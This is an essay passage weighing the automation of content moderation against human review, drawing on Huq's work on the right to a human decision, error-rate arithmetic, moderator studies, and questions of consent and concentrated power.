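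In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq answers the complaint that machines are opaque by comparing them with people. He points out that engineers can vary a program's inputs one at a time, keep records that reveal tampering, or choose a simpler model that is easier to interpret. Other people's minds are opaque too, and courts have needed elaborate rules of evidence to deal with what people say about their own thoughts.

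A program that nobody tests is no better than an unsupervised moderator. Discord could have found its faulty bans in May by comparing two lists, but it didn't. Outsiders usually can't run such tests without the company's permission. A regulator or a customer could require access, so this isn't a reason to prefer human moderators. But operators who argue for automation because it can be audited should be able to show the results of an audit.

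### Is there a right to a human decision?

Even a well-tested program makes mistakes, and many people think that anyone it harms should be able to have a person decide their case instead. European data protection law gives people a limited version of this right. Huq looked for a justification for the right when governments use software to distribute benefits or punishments, and found no good general one.

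One possible argument for automated enforcement is accuracy. Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode a statistical estimate of who would reoffend and made the predictions worse. He also reports that after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

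Dignity is another possible reason to prefer human decision-makers, but Huq doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. An official who judges someone in two minutes, perhaps with obvious dislike, can be more humiliating than a machine.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got help only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people with no valid claim, and that reviewers can't reliably tell people with valid claims from those without. He would rather spend the money for reviews on improving the system, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

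Review can add more mistakes than it removes if the software is accurate enough. Suppose software bans 1,000 accounts, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful bans but also 5% of the justified ones. Review then reduces the number of mistakes only if at least 59 of the bans were wrongful.

| Wrongful bans before review | Wrongful bans reversed | Justified bans reversed | Total mistakes after review |
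|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 65 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 53 |

With 100 wrongful bans, review reduces the number of mistakes from 100 to 65. With only 20, it increases them from 20 to 53, as Huq would predict. Review is still worthwhile in the second case if a wrongful ban is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful reinstatement (49 divided by 16). That seems likely for most permanent bans, because a site can ban a troublemaker again after the next offence, but an innocent person has no second chance. The result is different for dangerous accounts, such as those of people who prey on children.

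Huq's evidence also applies only partly to moderation. A probation officer predicting a crime may know little that the statistical tool doesn't, but a reviewer on the recipe site can read the thread and see that Ruth was joking with a friend. Huq would presumably say that the site should give the software the whole thread, but the site may not learn that the thread matters unless someone like Ruth appeals.

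Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to challenge decisions as well as oversight of the whole system. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the existing right has failed, but wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency. The disagreement is therefore more about what the affected person can do after a decision than about who makes the first one.

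### Whether a program can hold anyone to a norm

Some critics see enforcing a norm as something members do with one another, so greater accuracy wouldn't satisfy them. On their view, a norm binds people partly because they can ask each other for reasons, as the rude astronomer can when another member rebukes him. They conclude that a program can't hold members to a norm, even if it can make them comply, because it has no standing in the group.

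Huq's discussion of governments suggests that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supply earlier, when they choose a program's purpose and training data. Human officials often don't explain their decisions. The US Supreme Court typically turns down cases without giving reasons, and many moderators delete comments without explanation. A language model can now explain its verdict and change it when a member argues back.

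Reasons supplied in advance work best when a rule specifies which facts matter, as a speed limit does. A rule like "Be civil" doesn't specify them, so a member may well raise something that nobody considered when setting up the software.

Having a model write the reasons for a decision raises a different problem. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a decision. A human referee would then review and sign the decision, and the process would take five minutes instead of three hours. If the referee disagreed with the software, the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

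A claimant would get a ruling that gives reasons and is signed by a referee. But a referee who has spent five minutes on a case may be unable to defend those reasons, which would leave the claimant with nobody to argue with. The referee also knows that agreeing with the automated decision will cause less trouble than disagreeing.

The objection therefore allows the use of software, provided that a person accepts the program's reasons as their own and will abandon them if they turn out to be bad. Solove and Matsumi (2023) add in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws in human judgement don't by themselves justify replacing it. These considerations matter a great deal when a forum rebukes a member, but hardly at all when it deletes routine spam.

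### What members forget when they stop enforcing

Another objection is that people who used to enforce norms may lose the tact and restraint it takes, as de Laat predicted for Wikipedia's patrollers. When he was writing, bots already removed about half of the vandalism and sent a third of newcomers their first message. Members of a community who rarely enforce a norm may also stop noticing that they disagree about what it requires.

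Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe some of the knowledge at risk. They studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and similar services, and spoke to 26 moderators and 13 other members. Every community relaxed its written rules at certain times or in certain places. A Discord server about UFOs banned personal attacks but had a channel where members could insult each other for hours, although moderators still removed racist slurs. In a popular subreddit, a moderator deleted the phrase "snitches get stitches" from a heated thread because it had set off fights before, but didn't warn the user who posted it, who clearly hadn't meant to start a fight.

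Abonizio and colleagues distinguish shielding (removing harmful posts and people) from shepherding (coaching members who mean well). Many moderators found shepherding the most meaningful part of the job. They had too little time for it and didn't want software to take it over.

This supports replying to de Laat that if software deals with the spam, moderators have more time to practise the skills he values. But shepherding often begins with a removal. On one small server, a long-standing member posted a petition, which the rules prohibited. A moderator deleted it, then explained the rule and why it mattered. If a filter had deleted the petition and sent a standard notice, the moderator might not have known there was anything to explain.

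A community can avoid much of this by dividing the work according to the kind of breach. Software could remove spam on its own but refer petitions and quarrels to a moderator. The study doesn't show that moderators lose their skills, since it didn't follow communities before and after they automated. The research was also for Jigsaw, a unit of Google that develops tools to assist moderators, which gave two of the study's organisers an interest in favouring such tools.

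### Cheap rules and concentrated power

A group that enforces its rules by hand has a reason to keep them few. Suppose six volunteers can each spare five hours a week, and each rule takes three hours a week to enforce. They can enforce ten rules, and they have to drop one to add another. A filter can enforce an eleventh rule with almost no work from them, so one moderator's irritation may be enough to get it adopted. The burden falls on the members, who have more comments deleted and more rules to remember.

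Huq makes a similar point about governments. Full automation makes each additional use of a power easier, while human decisions slow the process down. He adds that machine learning needs a lot of data and computing, so it may mainly strengthen organisations that already have an advantage.

However, automated enforcement can also help people with little power. Volunteers can use a filter to protect a member from a harassment campaign too large for them to handle by hand. Inconsistent human enforcement also creates opportunities for abuse. *Content Moderation*, a page on Libertarianism.org, describes American officials pressing platforms to act against particular accounts. Because platforms leave many violations unpunished, officials can direct enforcement at their opponents without changing the rules. A program that treated every violation alike would make this harder.

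Automated enforcement would give more influence to whoever sets the threshold or writes the prompt, because a small change to either could affect millions of people overnight. Techdirt's *Moderation Is The Commodity* observes that platforms spent years presenting themselves as mere conduits and obscuring the moderation they did. It is hard to demand that a company justify a decision when it denies having made it.

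The people best placed to object to automated enforcement may have the least reason to do so. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe how elites get human attention while everyone else gets automated decisions, and cites content moderation as one example. If a person reviews a celebrity's complaint but a model reviews an ordinary user's, the celebrity may never find out how bad the model is. A platform could reduce this problem by putting famous accounts through the same process as all the others.

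### Consent and the freedom to leave

These objections would be much weaker if people had agreed to the system and could leave it. Lazar argues that power exercised through algorithms can be legitimate if it serves justified ends, follows proper procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. Consent is one source of that authority.

It works fairly well for a small forum. Suppose the recipe site has 300 members and a page of rules that Ruth read before joining. She knows who runs the site. If she finds the filter too strict, she can join another site that afternoon, and her friend from the bread thread may come along.

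A baker who finds most of her customers through an Instagram account with 40,000 followers is in a different position. She also accepted the terms of service, but refusing them would have meant giving up most of her income. She could open an account elsewhere in minutes, or even set up a rival platform with more lenient moderation, but neither would help unless her customers followed, and they might not.

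Many people also don't know what they have agreed to. Blackwell notes that some users don't know a platform has rules, and often learn of a rule only by breaking it. De Laat wants Wikipedia to ask contributors for consent to its patrols and, separately, for permission to use their edits for other purposes, such as training its tools. Contributors could refuse that permission and still edit, which would make their consent more meaningful.

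The freedom to leave is also of little use to someone who has been banned by mistake. Ruth doesn't want to leave, and the ban has already taken away whatever she would have lost by leaving. Even on a small site, users' consent and their freedom to leave mainly justify having unusual or strict rules, and they don't excuse misapplying them. On a platform that people need for their work, they do little to justify the rules either.

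### Spam, civility and permanent bans

Delegating enforcement to software is easiest to defend when breaches are clear, sanctions are reversible, the stakes are low, people can easily leave, and a named operator answers for mistakes. The table applies these conditions to three uses of software.

| Condition | Removing spam | Enforcing a civility rule | Permanently banning an account |
|---|---|---|---|
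| Clear breach | Usually | Often not | Depends on the rule |
| Reversible sanction | Yes, a moderator can restore the post | Partly, since the conversation moves on | Partly, since lost income and contacts may not come back |
| Low stakes | Usually | Usually, for a single comment | Not if someone needs the account |
| Easy exit | Rarely matters | Yes in a small forum | Not on a dominant platform |
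| Named operator | Easy to arrange | Moderators, if members can reach them | Often only a support form |

Spam removal meets most of the conditions for automated enforcement. Members rarely disagree about whether to remove advertisements for fake watches, and nobody gains moral insight from deleting them. Software can remove these posts immediately, as long as someone checks a sample and restores the occasional legitimate post, such as a genuine recommendation for a watchmaker.

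Software is better at flagging possible breaches of a civility rule for a moderator than at deciding what to do about them. It is often unclear whether a comment breaks the rule, the software lacks context that matters, and talking to the offender may do more good than deleting the comment. Automatic deletion can still make sense when no moderator is available. In the study by Abonizio and colleagues, a moderator from an area prone to natural disasters said that overzealous software would be fine during a hurricane, when the whole team might lose its connection. The alternative would be no moderation at all, and the moderators can review the deletions once they reconnect.

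A permanent ban is the worst candidate for automation, especially on a platform where people earn a living. A person should make that decision after reading the context and hearing from the account holder. Software can immediately suspend a network of 10,000 accounts that all post the same advertisement, which stops them without a permanent ban. A person can then review only the accounts whose owners give a plausible explanation, rather than all 10,000. Spammers may well automate their explanations too, which would give reviewers more to read, but a real customer caught up in the suspension would still have a way to regain access.
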